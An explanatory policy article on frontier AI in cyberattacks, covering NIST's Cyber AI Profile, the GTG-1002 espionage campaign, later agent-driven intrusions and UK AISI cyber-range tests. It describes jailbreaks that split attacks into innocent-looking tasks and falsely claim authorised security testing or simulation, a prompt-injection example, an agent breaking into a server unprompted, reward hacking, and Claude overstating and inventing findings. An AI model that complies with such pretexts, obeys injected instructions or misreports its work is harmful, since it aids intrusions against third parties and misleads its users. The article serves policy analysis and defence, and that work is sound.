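# Frontier AI as target and tool of cyberattacks: how governments frame the threat and justify duties on developers

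## AI as target, tool and defence: the basic distinction

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems and their data against theft, damage and unauthorised use. Attackers can break into, copy or corrupt an AI system, as they can other software. They can also use AI to attack other systems, while defenders can use it to find weaknesses and detect intruders. Governments that regulate the most capable AI models point to the danger that someone will attack or steal a model, and the danger that someone will use one to attack others.

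To prevent theft, a developer has to keep outsiders away from its model, but to prevent misuse, it has to watch its own customers and sometimes turn them down.

### Models, weights, agents and safeguards

A model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though each law defines the term differently. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

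Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model with access to software tools that let it act over many steps. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times with little human direction.

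Safeguards are measures that developers use to prevent misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A thief who copies the model's weights gets a model that is easier to misuse than the one the developer sells, because the filters and account checks run on the developer's servers and further training can remove the refusals.

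### Attacks on AI systems

Raunak and Cihon (2026) described an AI system under attack as the "object" of an incident in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their working definition comes from an existing government playbook and extends the usual test for a cybersecurity incident. It covers any event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the information on them. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system, and availability means that it works when people need it.

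Theft of a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality. An intruder might log in with an employee's stolen password and copy the file that holds the weights. The developer still has its model and may not notice the theft. It also cannot take the copy back, which is why weight theft has become a separate policy problem.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants false or manipulated examples in the data from which the model will learn. Suppose a company trains an email filter on messages that the public has labelled as spam or not spam. Someone who labels thousands of spam messages containing a certain phrase as "not spam" can teach the filter to let messages with that phrase through. The filter works normally on everything else, so ordinary testing may miss the fault.

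Prompt injection requires no access to the training data or the weights. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text and does not reliably separate them, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the material. If an assistant summarises a user's email, one incoming message might contain an instruction to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. With a chatbot that only writes text, the damage may stop at a bad summary, but an agent with access to the mail account could send the messages. Unlike a typical jailbreak, in which the user works against the developer's rules, prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party.

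An attacker can also extract a model, or some of what it learned, through its outputs. A rival company might send a hosted model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers to get an approximate copy without access to the weights. Other attacks of this kind target the training data. An attacker might study a medical model's answers to infer whether a particular patient's record was in the data (membership inference) or to reconstruct parts of the record (model inversion).

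Extraction is hard to classify as only an attack on AI or only a use of AI as a tool. Raunak and Cihon list model theft among attacks on AI, but they class distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as misuse when somebody does it to produce a version without safeguards. The technique may be the same in both cases, and the classification depends on its purpose.

AI systems also face ordinary cyberattacks. They run in data centres and cloud accounts and depend on chips, software libraries and datasets from other suppliers. Raunak and Cihon count a compromise of any of these as an attack on AI. Much of protecting a model is therefore conventional security work.

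### AI as the attacker's tool

An intrusion into a company's network usually goes through a series of stages. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), describes AI agents that can take part in most of them.

- Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out what computers, software and staff the target has. A model can read through a company's public pages and job adverts and draw up a list in minutes.
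- Deception of staff: many intrusions begin with a person who opens the wrong message. A model can write an email in the style of a supplier whom the recipient knows, or imitate a manager's voice on the telephone.
- Exploitation: the attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and needs an exploit, the working code that uses it. A model that is good at programming can help with both.
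- Credential harvesting: once inside, the attacker collects passwords and access keys. A model can search the files on one machine for them faster than a person can.
- Lateral movement: the attacker goes from the first machine to others. An agent can work out which of the stolen passwords open which systems and choose where to go next.
- Collection and removal of data: the attacker takes what is worth taking. A model can read a hundred thousand documents and pick out the contracts.

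None of these stages is new. Megas and colleagues think AI-enabled attacks differ in their speed and scale, how little effort they require, and how readily they adapt. They also expect AI to help people who previously lacked the skill to carry out attacks. They add in their draft that many AI-enabled attacks will probably go undetected until defenders understand them better. This warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are, because nobody can count undetected attacks.

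### AI as a defence

Defenders can use the same abilities. A model that finds a flaw in a program can report it to the program's maintainers. Large organisations receive far more security alerts than their staff can read. Megas and colleagues describe AI that separates real threats from noise and suggests what to do during an attack. They also mention teams experimenting with several agents that look for attacks together and check one another's work.

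Nelson (2026) describes three roles for AI in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, slides for the same May workshop. AI may be the victim of an incident. It may be a deceiver, helping an attacker send better fraudulent messages or a defender set up a fake system to lure intruders. It may also be a "force-multiplier", running an attack campaign for an attacker or detecting intrusions for a defender.

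Target, tool and defence are thus roles, and one AI system can fill all three in a single incident. A bank might use an agent as a defence, to read its network logs and cut off suspicious connections. If an attacker slips instructions into the logs, the agent becomes a target. If those instructions make it open up the bank's other systems, it also becomes the attacker's tool. A rule that addressed only one of these roles would miss part of the incident.

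### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The clearest official statement of the distinction is NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), published on 16 December 2025. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk that dates from 2014 and is now in version 2.0.

The Framework describes the outcomes an organisation should reach and leaves it to choose how to reach them. It has six top-level Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern, for instance, covers strategy, policies and assignment of responsibility, while Recover covers getting back to normal after an attack. The Functions divide into Categories, and the Categories into 106 Subcategories. A Community Profile applies these outcomes to one sector or technology and indicates which matter most there. NIST has written such profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

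The Cyber AI Profile keeps the Framework's list and adds three Focus Areas:

- Secure is about protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, including their data, suppliers and infrastructure. AI is the target.
- Defend is about using AI in the organisation's own cybersecurity work, and about the risks of doing so.
- Thwart is about withstanding attacks that other people carry out with AI. Here AI is the attacker's tool.

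Each Focus Area applies across all the Functions. For every Subcategory, the draft has one column of general remarks and one for each Focus Area, with advice, references and a proposed priority. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues distinguish from low. They acknowledge that the priorities are subjective and based on observation and expert judgement. A company that already follows the Framework can look up an outcome it knows and read what AI changes about it.

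The three areas depend on one another. An AI system used for defence is reliable only if it is itself secure, and knowing how attackers use AI helps an organisation work out what to protect against. Barbara Cuthill, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three."

### One Subcategory in three areas

Under Subcategory GV.RR-02, for example, an organisation establishes who is responsible for what in managing cybersecurity risk, and people know and keep to those responsibilities. GV stands for Govern and RR for the Category on roles, responsibilities and authorities. The general advice for AI is that a human should bear responsibility for an AI system's actions, but the more specific advice differs across the three areas.

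| Focus Area | Proposed priority | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 3 (foundational) | Decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do |
| Defend | 1 (high) | Define and assign responsibility for defensive actions by AI, such as automatic blocking |
| Thwart | 2 (moderate) | Give staff the task of strengthening the organisation's defences and resilience |

Suppose a hospital has an agent that books appointments. Under Secure, it has to settle who answers for the agent's mistakes. The hospital also has a security tool that disconnects any computer that looks infected. Under Defend, someone must decide in advance when the tool may act alone and who can reverse its actions, because a wrong decision could take a ward's machines offline within seconds. That may be why the Defend cell has the highest priority, although the draft gives no explicit reason. Under Thwart, the hospital faces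 criminals who write their emails with AI. Its own AI is not involved, so the advice is about people, and someone has to be responsible for making the hospital harder to break into.

The ranking is different for GV.RM-02, which covers how much risk an organisation is prepared to accept. Thwart has priority 1 and the other two areas have priority 2, because new kinds of attack may require new limits on that risk.

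Often, though, Thwart adds no advice specific to AI. The first 21 Subcategories in the Govern table cover context, risk strategy, roles, policy and oversight, and for twelve of them the only Thwart advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Megas and colleagues use the phrase where they found no consideration specific to AI. That is plausible for these governance questions, because an organisation needs a security policy whether or not an attack involves AI. But it means that the distinction between AI-enabled and other attacks matters less to the victim in practice than the three-part scheme suggests.

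### The January 2026 workshop and the state of the draft

NIST discussed the draft at a public workshop on 14 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants raised governance problems and asked for consistent terms, guidance tied to specific risks, and worked use cases. They also wondered how the Profile could stay stable while the technology changes. NIST's slides, *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, also list requests for more on testing, how far to trust AI decisions, and keeping a human in the loop, which means having a person review or approve what an AI system does.

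The written comments were more detailed. NIST counted more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, and over half of the comments were on the technical advice for particular Subcategories. Commenters wanted clearer descriptions of the Focus Areas and how they relate, and changes to the proposed priorities. They asked what NIST had meant by "standard cybersecurity practices apply". They also asked for separate treatment of AI agents, and for advice on an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of an AI product's components.

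NIST had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026, but it had not appeared by mid-November. NIST held three more online working sessions in April and May, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new title reflects only a change of vocabulary. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The renamed project keeps the same three areas. The December 2025 text remains a preliminary draft and carries a warning that it might change significantly.

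### What the scheme leaves out

The Profile advises organisations that run AI systems, want to use AI for their defence or want protection from AI-enabled attacks. Its section on audience mentions developers last, in a single line. The examples for Secure are restaurants that forecast demand, insurers that set premiums and power grids that balance loads. Megas and colleagues decline to define AI so that the Profile can cover everything from search engines to language models. That breadth suits a general guide, but it means that the scheme does not distinguish a frontier model from a spam filter. Frontier developers are part of the audience but have no separate role in it.

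The omission matters most under Thwart, the area covering what potential victims can do to strengthen their systems. Its description includes no requirements for the company whose model the attacker is using, although that company may be the only party able to see the misuse as it happens and cut off the account. The Profile offers governments useful vocabulary but no argument for requiring developers to test their models for hacking ability or refuse certain customers.

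In fairness, the Framework has always been about how an organisation manages its own risk, and NIST deals with developers elsewhere, for example in a separate profile on secure software development for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. The Cyber AI Profile is also not binding, but in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, lawyers predict that it could become the standard by which regulators and courts judge whether a company took reasonable care. That standard would suit a bank or a hospital much better than a company that trains frontier models.

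An agent that breaks into a system without anyone telling it to is a harder case. Suppose a company gives an agent a harmless task, and the agent breaks into another firm's server because something there would help it finish. Nobody jailbroke the agent or fed it hidden instructions.

Secure covers part of this, since the agent is one of the company's AI systems. Megas and colleagues also observe that AI behaves less predictably than other software and that someone must answer for autonomous systems. But Secure is mainly about protecting AI systems and what they rely on, and here the harm falls on an outsider. Accountability for autonomous systems also has only the foundational priority, as the hospital's booking agent showed. Thwart covers the other firm in practice, since good defences work against any intruder. However, its description concerns "adversarial" uses of AI, and in its example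 of autonomous agents, adversaries set them to work. The supposed case has no adversary. The operator and the victim can each find some relevant advice, but no Focus Area describes the event.

Raunak and Cihon's scheme comes closer. They distinguish AI as the object of an attack from AI as the "subject", which covers harm from the use or malfunction of a system whose security nobody has breached. This second category includes a state that runs hacking operations through accounts with an AI provider. It also includes "reward hacking", in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its makers did not intend, and an unprompted intrusion could well be a case of that. The category therefore combines deliberate misuse with malfunction, although a safeguard against malicious users does nothing about an agent that causes harm without a malicious user. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment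 firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, divides incidents by intent instead. Its slides, which draw on a 2021 white paper, list data poisoning and model extraction as intentional, and "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional, alongside user error.

NIST has since begun to treat the problem separately. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering two parts for its revised incident response guide, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ExecutiveGov reports that in October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies issued voluntary practices for frontier developers on agents that act without instruction during training and testing.

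## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: a commercial model as the attacker's tool

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group of hackers who used its model Claude to spy on companies and governments in 2025. The hackers worked through accounts with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and did not break into Anthropic or steal Claude's weights, so AI was purely a tool in this case. Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

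### The campaign

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. On 13 November it published its findings, along with a shorter post under the same title that blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state "with high confidence". A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, which cites the New York Times.

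The group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions and named none of the victims.

The hackers had built a software framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of the agent. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers jailbroke Claude by combining this splitting with a false claim that the work was defensive testing by a security firm, which was plausible because companies pay such firms to try to break into their networks.

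Claude then carried out most stages of an ordinary intrusion, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, and sorted the stolen material by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the break-in itself, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six decisions per target. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

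Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which at the peak numbered in the thousands, often several per second. (Anthropic's post first said "thousands of requests per second", and the company corrected it the next day.) *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) distinguishes "uplift", where AI makes a human attacker more capable, from "autonomy", where AI is the main operator throughout. GTG-1002 came close to autonomy, although people still made the important decisions.

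The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders doubted

Security researchers complained first about the evidence. Reports of this kind normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, as the researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Without them, outsiders could not search for the same intruders or check who they were. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the affair a "marketing stunt".

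According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules, since it sells access to a closed model. But Meta had released open-weight models and had the opposite interest, and we can't tell from either company's motives whether the campaign took place.

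The 80 to 90 percent figure also met with disbelief. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, argues in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the invented passwords and manual corrections point to advanced automation under human direction. Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave this reading some support when he told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. The estimate covers tactical work during the attacks, so it would presumably be lower if it included building the framework.

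Most of the tools were ordinary. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source network scanners, password crackers and similar programs. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial" but that the degree to which AI ran them was new.

Anthropic later reached much the same view from its own records. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users but differed in how it chained them together. The analysis makes the account of the campaign more precise but does not independently confirm it, because it uses Anthropic's own data and scoring.

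### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In 2026, researchers with no access to Anthropic's records provided better corroboration. Several had found servers that the attackers left open to the internet. These researchers often work for firms that sell security services, so they have their own reasons to stress the danger, but they could read the attackers' instructions directly.

The most detailed of these accounts concerns a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. Satter reported in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 19 October) that the hacker had broken into websites of more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge discovered the campaign while looking for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that sets AI agents to work on difficult problems.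 Working from instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites. A successful attempt typically took about 23 hours.

The agents got into roughly one site in twelve. Fagerland estimated that the AI models cost $5,000, or about $50 per success, so the hacker could afford the failures. The GTG-1002 operators had approved each important step, but Fagerland concluded that agents could now complete such intrusions without supervision.

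The harm is less certain, as Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. It identified the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said that the hacked site held only product support material.

Other cases did involve theft. In July, agents mapped 21 connected government systems in Taiwan, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security described agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies, in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

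A month earlier Gambit had reported on Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking extortion gang that used an agent from Cursor, a programming tool owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organisations. Gambit read 28 of the gang's chat sessions. The gang got the agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by claiming that they were part of a simulation (Claims Journal, 2026). An extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in 2025 had made a similar claim about authorised security testing, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025). Attackers were therefore using this kind of cover story before Anthropic described GTG-1002, and it still worked on another company's product a year later.

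Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of what the group had to build, which removes a good part of the human work that Klein had called the hardest.

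Most malicious users are still less ambitious. Only 54 of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used the model to move from one machine to another inside a network. Far more used it to write and disguise malware. The share of users rated medium risk or above rose from about 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

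### The argument for duties on developers

The case for putting duties on developers starts from Anthropic's access to the requests behind all of the attacks. Each of the thirty or so targets could at best notice an intruder in its own network. Because the separate tasks looked legitimate, only someone able to examine many of them together could have recognised the campaign, and the sustained activity did lead to its detection. Anthropic could then close the accounts and warn organisations that might not have known about the intrusion. No victim or government agency could have done all of this.

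The campaign most directly supports a duty to monitor. An attacker can split a forbidden job into permissible pieces, so the developer cannot rely on the model's refusals alone and has to look for patterns across requests and accounts. Since the campaign, Anthropic has begun to automatically block some requests to its most capable models, such as requests to develop ransomware, and is working on ways to recognise long autonomous attacks.

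Customer checks address the attackers' claim to work for a security firm. A model cannot reliably verify such a claim, but the company offering the model can ask customers for evidence. Guru and colleagues describe a Cyber Verification Program that lets defenders continue to make riskier requests of the kind attackers also make. Such checks take up some of honest researchers' time and reduce their privacy, and they may be harder for small firms and independent researchers to pass than for large companies.

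The sceptics' criticism somewhat strengthens the case for a reporting duty. Anthropic disclosed the campaign voluntarily, two months after detecting it, and chose what to include. It has since written that it has "a responsibility to disclose" malicious use, and its 2026 report contains indicators of compromise for several cases, but another developer could say nothing. A law could require developers to give the technical evidence to an authority that can check it, which would answer Beaumont's complaint better than a company's promise. Whether such a law covered a campaign like this one would depend on its threshold, since a handful of intrusions might not meet a definition of catastrophic risk such as California's.

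In 2025, Anthropic advised developers to keep investing in safeguards and to share information about threats, but it did not call for legal duties. It also defended the release of models with these abilities, arguing that defenders need them, and noted that its investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign.

Even a developer that does all of this will miss some attacks or catch them late. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it. Attackers can also steal an API key, the secret code that links a request to a customer's account. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, so his requests were mixed in with those of paying customers. Identity checks would not catch this, because the customer on record is genuine, but monitoring might still reveal a sudden change in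 what the customer appears to be doing.

In the Aur0ra case, an outside firm revealed the misuse. Cursor and SpaceX did not answer Reuters's request for comment, Satter reported, so it is unclear whether either had noticed the gang. A company that is well placed to see misuse may not look for it, which is one reason to make monitoring compulsory.

### Attackers who run the model themselves

The argument works only if the attacker's requests pass through the developer's servers, because someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no account for the developer to close.

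Some attackers in 2026 may have worked this way. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* describes a campaign in August and September against PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. The security firm GreyNoise found that the agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. DeepSeek publishes model weights, so the attacker could have run the model on their own machines. If so, neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI would have seen the requests.

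The autumn campaign apparently combined DeepSeek with Claude Code, although TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that it is very difficult to determine which models the hacker used. Anthropic could have detected, at most, any part done with Claude Code. Fagerland found the campaign, and he and Reuters tried to alert the victims. Both were possible only because the hacker had left his control panel open.

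Duties on developers therefore cover only part of the problem, but that part matters as long as the models that companies host on their own servers are better at hacking than those anyone can download. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that hosted models still had a lead, though it was shrinking. An attacker whom a developer turns away must use a weaker model and pay for the hardware to run it. But closer government supervision of hosted models makes unsupervised open models look more like a loophole, which increases the pressure to restrict them. LeCun's warning is more persuasive about this pressure than about why Anthropic published its report.

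### The argument for duties on software makers and network owners

The main objection to duties on developers is that they address the wrong part of the problem. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observe that the known campaigns relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. They argue that AI lets attackers exploit these weaknesses on a larger scale but does not yet get anyone into a network with sound basic security.

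If that is right, the best remedy is to close the gaps. A patch or a second login step stops an intruder whether he uses Claude, runs DeepSeek on his own computer or uses no AI at all. It also works against stolen API keys. Monitoring by Anthropic stops only people who use Anthropic's models, and many of them can switch to other models. Software makers decide how many flaws they ship and how quickly they fix them, and network owners decide whether to install the fixes, so it seems reasonable to place the duties on them. Card made a similar point when he complained that many organisations cannot get staff to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers already ruin them with simple scripts.

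Several cases from 2026 fit this view. BestHub's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude; OpenClaw Compromises 30,000 Instances* describes an attacker who compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in about six weeks, mainly through exposed login pages and weak passwords. *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, a review by the software distributor Softprom of three incidents, including the one in Taiwan, also traces the break-ins to long-known problems. The agents mostly failed against targets that had proper authentication and current patches.

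However, owners now have to patch quickly to stay ahead of attackers. PaperCut issued emergency patches on 27 August, when attackers were already exploiting the flaws. On 31 August the attacker whom GreyNoise observed began developing his own exploits with AI, and in less than four hours he went from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's system. An organisation that installs patches weekly could have met ordinary standards of care and still been too late. A developer that blocks or delays AI-assisted exploit development gives owners more time to patch, even if it cannot block every attacker.

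There are also signs that AI is beginning to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to discover several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The activist with the stolen keys used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, to break into at least four sites. These examples are few and again come from Anthropic, so they do not overturn Woodward and Rogoyski's account of how most attacks succeed. But they make it harder to leave the developer out, because the owners had no known fix to apply and the attackers worked out the exploits in conversation with the developer's model.

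## The UK's cyber tests of frontier models and the warnings based on them

Most of what outsiders know about GTG-1002 and the campaigns of 2026 came out because attackers were caught or careless. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tries to find out what new models can do before attackers demonstrate it. It has the models try to break into simulated networks and publishes the results, whereas the American tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on security, uses AISI's results in its public warnings. The tests cover AI as a tool for attackers and do not measure how well developers protect their models from theft.

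### How a cyber range works

AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots about hacking, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73 percent of the time. But each challenge tests only one skill, while an attacker in a real network has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

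AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether an AI agent can link the steps of an attack. Experts build a simulated network and, in the earlier ranges, arrange its vulnerabilities in a chain that begins where the attacker already has access. The agent receives a goal and works without human help. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. A step might be finding a password that opens the next machine. AISI counts the steps the agent completes, so it can measure progress even when an attempt fails. To solve the range, the agent must complete all 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

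Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so some of its failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher one.

The newest range, "Zero Energy", has no planned route, so there are no steps to count. The agent succeeds if it obtains a particular administrator credential. A "completed run" on this range is one that was not cut short by a technical fault.

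AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. This makes sense for measuring ability, because a model that refused to attack would otherwise score the same as one that didn't know how. The result also matters to the public because safeguards can fail. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 government release, states that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general jailbreak for a newer model, compared with minutes for its predecessor.

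Because the safeguards were switched off, the results also do not show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy findings by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Results from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

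| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not solved |
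| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not solved in any attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs |

Attempting the attack was cheap even before any model could complete it. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of AISI's tests of seven models released before March 2026, puts the cost at about £65 per attempt for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the seven. Such an attempt got about halfway, so £65 is not the price of a successful attack.

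Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took the success of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models. A government could not have removed this ability from the market by restricting Anthropic alone.

Mythos Preview improved between April and May through a later version of the same model. The later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten, though chance could explain a good part of that rise with so few attempts. However, it also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that control industrial equipment, which no model had solved before. AISI concluded that its estimates can change without the release of a new model. A law that required testing only at first release would miss such a change.

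AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The test represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its office, management and research systems are separate, its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated protection runs on its machines. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

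GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Engadget. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

How the models succeeded may matter more than how long they took. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI emphasises that the models found routes it had not built into the range. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Woodward and Rogoyski put the duties on network owners because the campaigns of 2026 relied mostly on well-known weaknesses. Zero Energy is evidence that AI can also get through a network whose owner has fixed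 the obvious weaknesses, although so far only in a simulation.

### Doubling times

AISI also estimates how fast models' hacking ability is growing, using a separate set of shorter tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

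AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

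Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either curve predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend on one unusual result. AISI's analysis of software engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit research group, gives a similar figure of 4.2 months.

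The method works less well for the strongest models. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can tell that the model's horizon is long but not how long. AISI also limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, a fraction of what it allows on the ranges, to keep models comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

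Official statements can quickly become outdated as these estimates change. The December 2025 release included the eight-month figure, and AISI had nearly halved it by February. According to the same release, AISI's report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

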